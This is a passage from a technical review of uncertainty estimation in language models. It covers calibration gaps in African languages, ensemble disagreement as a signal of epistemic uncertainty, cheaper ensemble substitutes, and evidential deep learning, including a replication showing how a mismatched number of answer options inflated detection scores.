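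Grimbly also machine-translated the African-language questions into English for the eight models below 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06. For questions of equal difficulty in English, the gap shrank from 0.18 to 0.14. The translation model had only 600 million parameters, so its mistakes may account for part of the remaining gap. On elementary mathematics, where the answer options are mostly numbers, the raw gap was only about half as large as on the full test. Both results suggest that trouble reading the language causes some of the gap, but they don't show whether it acts through accuracy or confidence.

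Asking the models to state their confidence did not improve their calibration. On AfriMMLU, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 in the African languages, compared with 0.429 for token probability. In English both were 0.231. The models chose different answers under the two prompts on 27% of the African-language questions, but where the answers agreed, the ECE of stated confidence was still 0.105 higher. The result may be specific to AfriMMLU, since the difference on AfriXNLI was only 0.009. The comparison leaves out the roughly 9% of African-language replies that lacked a readable answer or confidence.

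Self-consistency showed much the same pattern as token probability. Sampling 40 answers instead of 10 raised AUROC on African languages by at most 0.024 in the three models tested.

### How many questions a model can answer at its English error rate

Someone deploying a model may care less about why the gap exists than about how many questions the model can safely answer. Grimbly sorts a model's answers in an African language from most to least confident, then finds the largest share, starting from the most confident, with an error rate no higher than the model's error rate on all the English questions. A share of 100% would mean that answering in that language is as safe as answering in English.

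Even a perfect ranking would not reach 100%, because there are too few right answers. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions in English and 35% in Wolof. Its English error rate is 30%. With a perfect ranking, the 35 right answers out of 100 come first, and the model can then add 15 wrong ones before errors exceed 30%. It answers 50 questions, which is the ratio of the two accuracies:

largest possible share = accuracy in the African language / accuracy in English

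Across the seven models and 16 languages, a perfect ranking would have allowed 50.8% of answers, while the actual ranking allowed 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). Low accuracy accounts for about 49 percentage points of the shortfall from 100%, and poor ranking for another 43. Swahili did best, at around 20%, and most languages were below 10%. A random order allowed none. Ordering the answers in African languages by the model's confidence on the English version of the same question allowed only 0.2%, so confidence in the African language carries some information that confidence in English does not.

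The English error rate is sometimes a lenient standard. Aya Expanse was wrong on 45% of the English questions, yet it could answer only 4% of the African ones without exceeding that rate. The 7.6% is also somewhat optimistic because Grimbly chose each cut-off using the correct answers, whereas a real system would have to set it in advance.

### What recalibration cannot change

Platt scaling is a common form of recalibration. It passes each confidence c through a curve with two adjustable numbers, s and t, fitted on questions with known answers:

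new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s × ln(c / (1 − c)) + t)))

With s = 0.5 and t = −1.5, for example, confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.40, 0.31 and 0.21. These are much more realistic for a model that is right about a third of the time. Scaling keeps the answers in the same order as long as s is positive, because the curve then always rises.

Grimbly fitted a separate curve for each model and language on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. AUROC did not change, and the share of questions the models could answer at their English error rate stayed at 7.5%. The ECE of stated confidence also fell, to 0.04, while its AUROC stayed near chance.

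This limit applies to any correction that always rises, however flexible its shape. The group corrections for computer code described earlier could improve the ranking because they moved Rust programs relative to Python ones. A single curve for Wolof can't reorder the Wolof answers. Deferring better in Wolof requires new information about individual answers or a more accurate model. Recalibration is still useful because users can then see that most answers have only about a one-in-three chance of being right and should go to someone else.

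### What a fair comparison has to report

Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw gap and a difficulty-adjusted one, and naming the English questions and the difficulty score used for the adjustment. Both gaps are necessary because, in the results above, the same data give a gap of 0.216, 0.191 or almost nothing. The report should also include accuracy at each level of difficulty, so that readers can tell whether questions rated equally difficult were equally difficult for the model. It should name the source of the translations too, given how much this changed the results of Du and colleagues.

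A better difficulty score would help more than another method of adjustment. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a strict way to hold difficulty constant, by computing AUROC only over pairs of questions that the same share of other models solved. To compare languages, that share would have to come from the African versions of the questions as well as the English ones. But on AfriMMLU the tested models were right only 31% to 40% of the time in the African languages, where guessing gives 25%, so their errors would be a weak guide to which questions are hard. Researchers will have trouble measuring difficulty in these languages until more models score well above chance in them.

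## Do ensembles reveal what a model does not know?

Better deferral in Wolof would require extra information, and other models are one possible source. An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question. In a deep ensemble, the standard kind, developers train several networks on the same data, starting each from different random weights. The networks should agree when the data determine the answer, but they may differ when the data don't, because nothing in training pushes them towards the same answer. Many researchers therefore treat disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

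The answers behind self-consistency differ only because sampling is random. Ensemble members differ because their training left something open.

### Splitting the uncertainty of an average

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability. For probabilities q_k it is

H(q) = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k

in units called nats. If we average the members' probabilities, the entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

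H(average prediction) = mean of the members' own entropies + disagreement

Disagreement here is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each member to the averaged prediction. Papers also call it mutual information, or BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). With two members and two possible answers, the split works like this:

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
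|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The split can distinguish two confident members that contradict each other from two undecided ones, which the average alone cannot do because it is (0.5, 0.5) for both of the first two pairs.

Many papers label the mean entropy of the members' predictions "aleatoric" and the disagreement between members "epistemic". Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object that the mean entropy also includes any ignorance that all the members share. For example, if both models in a two-member ensemble assign 50% to each outcome, their disagreement is zero whether they are predicting a fair coin flip or answering a yes-or-no question in Wolof that neither can interpret.

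The third pair is more dangerous because every number in the row stays low even if both members are confident and wrong. Aldomà and colleagues describe this failure and add that disagreement among M members cannot exceed ln M, which is 0.693 for two members and 1.609 for five, so a strange input and a much stranger one can get nearly the same score. This limit matters little for exam questions with four options, where disagreement can't exceed ln 4 = 1.386 however many members there are, and shared mistakes are the bigger problem.

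Their experiment with animal and vehicle photographs also compared signals for deciding which images a five-member ensemble should decline when a fifth of the images showed house numbers. Disagreement among the members was the worst signal. Mean member entropy and the plain top probability both did better.

### Visible and invisible ignorance

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of a language model's ignorance an ensemble can detect. They start from the epistemic part of the next-token loss, which is whatever lies above the irreducible loss E. They then compare the members' average loss with the loss of the ensemble's combined prediction:

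mean member loss − E = (mean member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

The first bracket is the loss that combining the members removes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part, because it is positive only when the members disagree. The second bracket is the invisible part, which remains after the members are combined. It includes errors from the models' limited capacity and anything else that all members get wrong.

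To combine the members, they mostly average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the right answer to the Wolof question is "yes", and the members give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303 nats, or 1.204 on average. The combined prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.693. Since the question has a definite answer, E is zero, so 0.511 nats are visible and 0.693 are invisible. The 0.511 differs from the 0.368 in the table because the two measures weigh disagreement differently. They are nearly equal when the members' predictions are close. If both members give "yes" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.303 nats and none of it is visible.

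The main measurements come from groups of models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data. Three public families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, include such groups. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested them on 96 passages of English from web pages collected in August 2026:

| Family | Members | Parameters per member | Visible share of epistemic loss |
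|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 | 14 million | 8.1% |
| Pythia | 8 | 405 million | 11.7% |
| DataDecide (C4) | 3 | 7 million | 5.3% |
| DataDecide (C4) | 3 | 1.28 billion | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 3 | 447 million | 9.3% |
| Delphi | 3 | 9.7 billion | 14.4% |

These shares include a correction that estimates what a very large ensemble would show, so adding more seeds would not reveal the remaining 86% to 95%.

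The shares also depend on E, which nobody knows for real text. The table uses 0.334 nats per byte, the lowest loss any tested model achieved on these passages. Apart from sampling error, the true E cannot be higher. If it is lower, more of the members' loss is reducible and the visible share is smaller. At 0.260, the bottom of the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible, the share for the largest Delphi models falls from 14.4% to 8.7%.

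Disagreement between ensemble members can still help to rank inputs, even if it reveals only a small share of the epistemic loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated this loss at individual points in a text by comparing the members with a stronger model, then tried to predict it from the members' disagreement and from a single model's entropy. In the largest models of four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation, and entropy explained 10% to 27%. In their own small models, which process text one byte at a time, entropy did better at every size. The test also uses the stronger model as a stand-in for the truth, so it misses any ignorance that the stronger model shares with the members.

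### Larger models disagree less

Both parts of the epistemic loss shrink as models grow, approximately as power laws in the number of parameters N:

visible part ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between 0.12 and 0.20

invisible part ∝ N^(−α), with α between 0.24 and 0.33

Across the public families, the visible part falls by 24% to 37% with ten times as many parameters and the invisible part falls by 43% to 53%, so the visible share rises with size. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the visible share would be 17% to 33% at the best estimate of E, so most of the ignorance would still be invisible.

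The exponent γ doesn't depend on E, but whether the share rises with model size does. If E were zero, the share would fall with size in all the public families. For Delphi, it would fall from 4.6% in the smallest models to 3.6% in the largest. The trend reverses only if E is below about 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family. These thresholds are below the plausible range for E of 0.260 to 0.334, but that range assumes the power laws are correct.

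Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, is more pessimistic about shrinking disagreement. Suppose we pair up models so that each pair contains one that predicts (0.9, 0.1) and one that predicts (0.1, 0.9). Every pair averages to (0.5, 0.5), so the pairs agree perfectly even though the models within each pair disagree. Kirsch proves that disagreement between such sub-ensembles goes to zero as they grow, and suggests that a wide network acts like a sub-ensemble because it averages over many internal units. Several wide networks could then agree with each other despite disagreement within each one.

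Kirsch's experiments used small networks and image models. One combined 24 image classifiers, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, into sub-ensembles of up to 12. As the sub-ensembles grew, disagreement on pictures of house numbers shrank and became somewhat worse at separating those pictures from the familiar photographs. In another experiment, ten-member ensembles of handwritten-digit classifiers disagreed less as the networks became wider, although accuracy stayed about the same. Their disagreement still became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, so disagreement can fall without any loss of discrimination.

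Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide digit classifier. Their predictions disagreed almost as much as those of ten separately trained networks. This supports the idea of hidden disagreement, but Kirsch cautions that it doesn't prove that internal averaging causes the decline.

Kirsch and Ravanbakhsh et al. agree that ensemble members disagree less as models get larger. Kirsch thinks this reduced disagreement probably underestimates epistemic uncertainty, while Ravanbakhsh et al. compare it with total ignorance, which they find falls even faster. Either way, a deferral threshold chosen on small models would be too high for larger ones, which disagree less even when they are wrong.

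In the byte-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, disagreement between ensemble members changed little after the first 25 bytes of training text per parameter, even when training continued to 400. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should fall as relevant data grow, so disagreement did poorly by this standard.

### Specialised text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the seed ensembles on four kinds of specialised text: folk tunes in letter notation, chemical formulas written as strings, chess games and computer-checkable mathematical proofs. The models in an ensemble generally disagreed more than on web text, sometimes several times more, but disagreement still fell roughly as a power law as model size increased.

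This is encouraging, because disagreement rose on input that was probably less familiar. But the models may have seen some text of each kind, and the results don't establish how much of their ignorance about that input showed up as disagreement. The members' losses and the irreducible loss also differ between kinds of text.

On ordinary web text, one larger model usually predicted better than an ensemble with the same total number of parameters, but on specialised text many ensembles beat the larger model. An ensemble might therefore give someone with a fixed budget and unusual input better accuracy as well as a confidence signal.

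### Cheaper ways to get several predictions

Training a large language model several times is too expensive for most developers, so researchers use substitutes that share most or all of the training:

| Method | What differs between the predictions |
|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and usually data order |
| Late branching | Only the last part of training |
| LoRA ensemble | Small matrices added to one frozen model |
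| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are switched off |
| Laplace approximation | Weights drawn from a bell curve around one trained model |
| Draft models | Small models trained to imitate the large one |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. In a LoRA ensemble, several adapters share one large model. The Laplace approximation needs no further training. It estimates how sharply the loss would rise if each weight changed, then draws new weights from a distribution that is narrower for weights where the rise would be sharper.

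Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what shared training costs. They trained byte-level models of up to 170 million parameters, copied each one at four points in training and let the copy continue with the remaining data in a different order. They then compared the disagreement between original and copy with that between two fully separate models. If b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total, the share of disagreement lost was approximately

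lost share = 0.857 × (b / T)^0.445

| Split after | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 1% of training | 11% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

Splitting halfway through training saves only a quarter of the compute needed to train two separate models, but loses 63% of their disagreement. The latest split tested was at 62.5% of training, so the figure for a split at 90% is an extrapolation. The formula must also fail near the end of training, because it gives a loss of 86% for two identical models, when the correct loss is 100%. Each model size had only one original and one separate comparison model, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

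LoRA ensembles lost more of the disagreement between models. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained two adapters from the 62.5% point, the adapters disagreed only a quarter to half as much as a fully trained original and copy from the same point, and 9% to 18% as much as separate models. Making the adapters larger did not consistently increase the disagreement. The adapters' training settings also differed from those of the full copies, so their small size may not explain the whole difference.

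The researchers expect the same limitation in other methods that explore variations around one trained model, which would include the Laplace approximation, but they did not test them.

Some evidence favours LoRA ensembles. A 2026 study by Mühlematter and colleagues, discussed by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, reported good diversity and calibration on classification tasks. It compared LoRA with other ways of fine-tuning members from one shared model, not with separately pretrained models. The two results are compatible, because adapters may differ usefully in how they apply a pretrained model to a new task while all lacking whatever the pretraining left out. For a language missing from the pretraining text, that shared gap matters more than the useful differences.

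Training ensemble members to disagree doesn't solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a late copy of a model for disagreeing with its original, disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its earlier level. But most of the new disagreement came from damage to the models. Their individual predictions became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit to the ensemble.

### Small models that imitate the disagreement

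In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) estimate a large model's uncertainty with draft models. These are small models that many systems already use to speed up text generation by proposing tokens for the large model to check. Their method works as follows:

1. Add small random changes to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to produce three versions of it. The disagreement between these versions serves as the "true" epistemic uncertainty.
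2. Have the large model write four answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English.
3. Train six draft models of 3 billion parameters on these answers, giving them separate parts of the data so that they don't all become alike.
4. Train one more model to imitate the average prediction of the altered large models.
5. Add the disagreement among the drafts to the divergence between their average and the prediction of the model from step 4.

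Because of the second term in step 5, the estimate can be high when the drafts agree with each other but differ from the large model. Some of that difference may be due to the drafts' smaller size.

Training the drafts reduced the typical error of the uncertainty estimate from 0.327 to 0.204 and raised its rank correlation with the "true" values from 0.878 to 0.917. But training did not help find wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts, 0.785 with untrained ones and 0.782 with TokUR, a method that runs altered versions of the large model itself. After a correction fitted on held-out answers, the ECE was lower with trained drafts (0.058) than with untrained ones (0.076).

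Whether draft models save compute depends on their size. Counting one pass of the large model, six drafts of 3 billion parameters each use 8% more compute than TokUR, while six of 1 billion each use 42% less and reach an AUROC of 0.778.

The main weakness is the reference value, because the three altered models come from one finished model and share all its training. They probably disagree much less than separately trained models would, and a draft ensemble that imitated them perfectly would have the same limitation. Park and colleagues also tested only English mathematics, so the results don't show whether the estimate rises on an unfamiliar language.

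### Ensembles with less training data

An early study of ensembles and scarce data in language processing was by Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*. They varied the amount of labelled training data in three languages:

- *English*: recognising what a user wants from a voice command, with 10,000 to 15,000 training examples.
- *Danish*: finding names in news text, with 1,000 to 4,000.
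- *Finnish*: labelling parts of speech, with 5,000 to 10,000.

They compared LSTMs, an older type of network that they trained from scratch, with versions of BERT already trained on a large amount of text in each language. The unfamiliar inputs were voice commands outside the system's range in English, tweets in Danish, and a mix of tweets, forum posts, hospital records and poetry in Finnish. With the largest training sets, the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar input was:

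| Model | English | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single LSTM | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| BERT with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DDU BERT | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The DDU method also models which internal features are typical of the training data. Each figure is the best result from several uncertainty measures, and no measure was best throughout. The ensemble beat the single LSTM in all three languages. In Danish, which had the least labelled data, pretraining helped far more than an ensemble did.

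Ulmer and colleagues also checked whether models were more uncertain about words on which their loss was higher. In Danish, the rank correlation between uncertainty and loss fell from 0.56 on news to 0.25 on tweets for DDU BERT, but stayed at about 0.45 for the LSTM ensemble. They conclude that models trained from scratch give more reliable uncertainty on unfamiliar text, but the Finnish results do not support this. There, the correlation fell for both models and remained higher for DDU BERT (0.26, against 0.19 for the LSTM ensemble).

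Ulmer and colleagues found that more training data could make uncertainty less informative. On the Danish tweets, the models trained on the fewest examples had the strongest correlation between uncertainty and loss. The researchers suspect that longer fine-tuning makes a pretrained model forget features that would have helped it detect unfamiliar text, but they did not test this. The Danish test set was also small, with only 109 tweets.

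The study reduced the labelled data for a task, not the amount of text in the language, and its BERT models had already been trained on Danish or Finnish text. Its conditions therefore resemble those of a language with plenty of text but few labels, an easier case than Wolof or Ewe.

Later experiments tested other parts of the question, including two described above that used an ensemble on unfamiliar Java code and Monte Carlo dropout on unseen scripts. Both had mixed results. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues add evidence from much larger models tested on specialised text, but they included no low-resource languages.

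### A language that no member has learned

If no member of an ensemble has learned Wolof, three things can happen. The members may predict different answers, so disagreement is high and the ensemble works as intended. They may all spread their probability evenly, so total entropy is high but disagreement is zero. Or they may all assign high probability to the same wrong answer, for example because a Wolof word resembles a French one, so total entropy and disagreement are both low.

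Models trained on the same text with the same tokeniser can make the same mistake for many reasons, and even different models can share a mistake. In the speech study by Yanuka and colleagues, the probes for the two recognisers each assigned about two thirds of the 43 unseen languages to Thai. Both probes must therefore have assigned at least 14 of the same languages to Thai, and comparing them would have shown perfect agreement on those languages.

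Ensemble members trained on different data should share fewer gaps in knowledge, but the benefit may be modest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3 models of similar size, which differ in both data and training procedure. According to the fitted power laws, disagreement at 1 billion parameters was 0.029 nats per byte for these pairs and 0.021 to 0.027 for models that differed only in their seed. This comparison is rough because the families also differ in other ways, and the text was English, which all the models model well. The difference might be larger in a language that only one member has learned.

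Disagreement between ensemble members is a better reason to defer than agreement is to trust an answer. If two members confidently contradict each other on a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. If they agree on a question in Wolof, both may be right, or both may be wrong because they have the same gap in knowledge.

Aldomà and colleagues propose a separate estimate of how probable the input is, given the training data. When they gave their image ensemble the true input probabilities, it became much better at choosing which images to answer. No real system has these probabilities, and models that estimate them sometimes assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. For text, perplexity is one such estimate. It can flag an unfamiliar language even when all the ensemble members agree on an answer, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

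## Can a model learn to report how much evidence it has?

All the members of an ensemble can lack the same knowledge, and then their agreement means little. Evidential deep learning instead trains a single model to output an amount of evidence along with its answer. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the method for image classifiers in 2018. It takes little compute because the model usually has to run only once per question.

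### Evidence, strength and vacuity

The method needs a fixed list of K possible answers, such as the four options of an exam question. It works as follows:

1. The network computes a score z_k for each option, as usual.
2. A function that never goes below zero turns each score into evidence. A common choice is softplus, e_k = ln(1 + exp(z_k)).
3. Adding one to the evidence gives the Dirichlet parameters, α_k = e_k + 1.
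4. The sum of these parameters is the total strength, S.
5. The probability of option k is α_k / S.
6. Vacuity, the measure of missing evidence, is K / S.

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of probabilities. If every α_k is 1, all possible sets of probabilities for the four options are equally likely. As S grows, the distribution narrows around the average in step 5. The parameters work like counts. The model starts with one imaginary observation of each option, and the evidence adds to these counts.

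| Evidence for A, B, C, D | S | Probability of A | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

No evidence and evenly split evidence give the same probabilities but different vacuity. In principle, a model could therefore give 50% for both the fair coin and the yes-or-no question in Wolof, but report a vacuity near 0 for the coin and near 1 for the Wolof question.

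However, it can't express every combination of probability and evidence. Wang (2026) proves in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction* that the top probability can be at most 1 − (K − 1)/S. With four options, a probability of 0.99 requires an S of at least 300, so vacuity can't exceed 0.013. A model that is almost certain of a wrong answer in Wolof will therefore also have low vacuity.

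The function used in step 2 also affects which training examples the model can learn from. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) shows that existing functions create regions of zero evidence, where the model cannot learn from a training example. Softplus reduces this problem because its output never reaches exactly zero.

### The training loss and the information bottleneck

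The usual loss for one training example is

loss = Σ_k [(y_k − α_k/S)² + α_k(S − α_k) / (S²(S + 1))]

where y_k is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The first term is the squared error of the average probabilities. The second is their variance under the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as S grows. With evidence of 16 for A and none for the rest, the loss is 0.04 if A is correct and 1.64 if B is correct. With no evidence at all, it is 0.90 either way. Producing evidence therefore pays only when the model is right often enough.

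Developers add a penalty for evidence that supports wrong options. To calculate it, they set the evidence for the correct option to zero and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting Dirichlet distribution and the one with no evidence. Nothing limits the evidence for the correct option. Raising it from 16 to 160 lowers the loss from 0.04 to less than 0.001, so training keeps increasing it. As a result, a model fine-tuned on a small dataset can still become overconfident.

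Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, tried to fix this with an information bottleneck, a technique that discards information in the input that does not help to predict the answer. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied Java code.) For each option, their model outputs a mean score μ_k and a spread σ_k instead of a single score. The method draws, say, 20 random scores from the corresponding normal distribution, averages the loss over them and adds

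penalty = (β/2) Σ_k (μ_k² + σ_k² − 2 ln σ_k)

where β sets the strength. The penalty is lowest when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. Large scores therefore have a cost, and the model produces them only if they improve its predictions enough. The extra computation is about 2%.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on several sets of English multiple-choice questions and measured its ECE on new questions from the same set:

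| Method | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | SciQ | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.057 | 0.080 |
| Ensemble | 0.182 | 0.101 | 0.057 | 0.078 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.185 | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| Standard evidential learning | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.065 |
| With information bottleneck | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.045 |

The information bottleneck reduced ECE on all four sets, and accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. Standard evidential learning made calibration worse on SciQ, where its ECE was 0.111. The model answered 93% of SciQ questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.07 of that error, and the rest must be underconfidence. These results are good evidence that the information bottleneck improves calibration on familiar questions, but they don't establish that S measures what the model has learned.

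### Results on shifted data

The scores from a language model trained in the usual way do not give a meaningful S, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, (10, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −10, −10, −10) give the same probabilities, but with softplus the first set gives a vacuity of 0.25 and the second 0.85.

*Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore corrects the scores separately for each question. The method leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small network that takes the model's last internal representation and outputs a distribution over scale factors. It draws 20 factors, multiplies all the question's scores by each one, converts the results to Dirichlet parameters and averages the predictions. This doesn't change the model's answer, because every option gets the same positive factor.

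They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and used MMLU exam questions in subjects such as mathematics and computer science as unfamiliar input. They report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). A random ranking's AUPR equals the share of familiar questions in the mix, so the figures are not comparable with AUROC. With the model's top probability as the signal, the method raised AUPR from 0.898, the result of ordinary fine-tuning, to 0.917. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between ensemble members and is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, can also be computed from a Dirichlet distribution. Its AUPR was only 0.898, the same as for the top probability after ordinary fine-tuning.

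S was also less useful than the top probability for finding errors. When Chun and colleagues ranked the OpenBookQA answers by S, the AUPR for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.946, compared with about 0.97 for the top probability. It seems that the method improves the probabilities slightly but the evidence itself adds little.

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) trained a model to imitate an ensemble. The ensemble, or teacher, was Mistral 7B run with 10 to 20 differently worded prompts. The student was the same model with a Dirichlet output, trained to make the teacher's varied predictions likely under that distribution. It was 11 to 36 times faster than the teacher.

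The researchers trained the student on Amazon product reviews, labelled positive or negative, and measured how well its uncertainty separated other text from these reviews. The AUROCs were:

| Unfamiliar text | Teacher, epistemic | Student, epistemic | Student, aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| YouTube comments | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

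The student did much better than its teacher on film reviews, so it can't have learned this ability from the teacher's uncertainty. Nemani and colleagues attribute it to side effects of the training procedure and of the Dirichlet output. The student's "aleatoric" uncertainty also detected unfamiliar text at least as well as its "epistemic" uncertainty, so these labels don't reliably describe what the two numbers measure.

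Another problem with the Yahoo result is that the Amazon task has two classes and the Yahoo task has ten. Entropy can't exceed ln 2 = 0.69 with two classes, but it can reach ln 10 = 2.30 with ten. The student's mean total uncertainty on Yahoo was 2.16, which is higher than any Amazon review could get. McNamara (2026) pointed out this dependence on the number of classes in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* and found that a similar mismatch had inflated the results of Li and colleagues.

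### How a fifth answer option inflated detection scores

Li and colleagues also tested whether vacuity could detect unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA and used questions from three other datasets as unfamiliar input. For Llama 3 8B with the information bottleneck, they reported AUROCs of 0.926 on ARC-Challenge, 0.948 on ARC-Easy and 0.855 on CommonsenseQA.

McNamara came close to these numbers with the published code but not with an independent implementation. The published code scored the familiar questions with four options and all three unfamiliar sets with five. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, but 99.5% of the ARC questions have four.

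Vacuity is K/S, so it depends directly on the number of options, K. A familiar question with four options and an S of 20 has a vacuity of 4/20 = 0.20. An unfamiliar question with the same evidence and an empty fifth option has a vacuity of 5/21 = 0.24. The detector then ranks the second question as less familiar only because it has an extra option. In the published code, the fifth option received the model's score for the letter "E" instead of being left empty, which also lowered the top probability on unfamiliar questions.

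McNamara reran the published code with five options for the unfamiliar questions and then with four. The AUROCs of vacuity were:

| Unfamiliar questions | Bottleneck, five options | Bottleneck, four options | Standard, five options | Standard, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.961 | 0.596 | 0.855 | 0.546 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.967 | 0.670 | 0.866 | 0.601 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.941 | 0.597 | 0.873 | 0.650 |
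| MMLU mathematics | 0.979 | 0.865 | 0.951 | 0.918 |

Matching the number of options in CommonsenseQA meant removing the questions whose right answer was "E", so part of that drop could come from the change in questions. The ARC comparisons do not have this problem. The mathematics questions have four options, and McNamara added a fifth only to test its effect.

Another test isolated the cause. In the independent implementation, standard evidential learning had an AUROC of 0.581 on ARC-Challenge. Adding one empty option to the unfamiliar questions raised it to 0.851, and adding four raised it to 0.926. When McNamara added the same number of empty options to both sets, AUROC stayed at exactly 0.581. If m empty options are added to a question with vacuity u, its new vacuity is

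new vacuity = u(K + m) / (K + m × u)

This always rises with u, so adding options to every question can't change the ranking.

A mismatch distorts AUROC most when the two sets have similar vacuity, because a small shift then changes the order of many pairs. It can make a nearby dataset look more unfamiliar than a distant one. In McNamara's implementation of the bottleneck method, mismatched options gave an AUROC of 0.972 for ARC-Easy and 0.939 for mathematics. With matched options, the AUROCs were 0.545 and 0.723.

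ARC and OpenBookQA both consist mainly of school science questions, so a low AUROC on ARC may mean that the questions were not very unfamiliar. Mathematics is a larger change of subject, and the model produces less evidence for its answers. But the mathematics questions are probably also harder, so vacuity could be responding to difficulty. The top probability detected the mathematics questions about as well, with an AUROC of 0.914 for the bottleneck method and 0.912 for the standard one. When McNamara repeated the test with Qwen3.5-9B, the bottleneck method's AUROC on ARC-Easy was 0.406, so vacuity tended to be lower on these supposedly unfamiliar questions, possibly because they were easier.

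The exact levels are uncertain because McNamara ran each method only once, and the two implementations of the bottleneck method differed by 0.142 on mathematics. The size of the drop on ARC is much clearer because McNamara saw it in both implementations and both models.

The five-option setting seems to have come from earlier code for the Laplace approximation, and at least one later project copied it. McNamara argues that comparisons between methods within each study still hold because all the methods used the same setting. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since on mathematics the bottleneck method beat the standard one with five options but lost with four. This reversal does not concern the calibration results in the previous table. McNamara's reruns also gave the bottleneck method a lower ECE than standard evidential learning on OpenBookQA.

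### Why ordinary labels do not determine S

Even with matched options, it is unclear whether S is related to the amount of training data. Dirichlet parameters of (17, 1, 1, 1), where S is 20, and (170, 10, 10, 10), where S is 200, both give option A a probability of 0.85. If the dataset contains a single label for a question, that label is equally likely under both, so it can't be used to tell which S is right. Several independent labels for the same question would help, but most datasets have only one per question.

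Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what determines S instead. They show that many evidential losses, though researchers derived them in different ways, all fit the model's output to a fixed target. For the most common type, a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would learn

α_k = 1 + ν × (true probability of option k)

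where ν is a setting that the developer chooses. Adding up the parameters gives S = K + ν. With four options and ν = 16, every familiar question would have an S of 20 and a vacuity of 0.2, however much data the model had learned from. The squared-error loss given earlier also has a fixed target, but no simple formula for it.

They confirmed this on image classifiers trained with four evidential methods. As the training set grew, accuracy rose, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant when it should have fallen.

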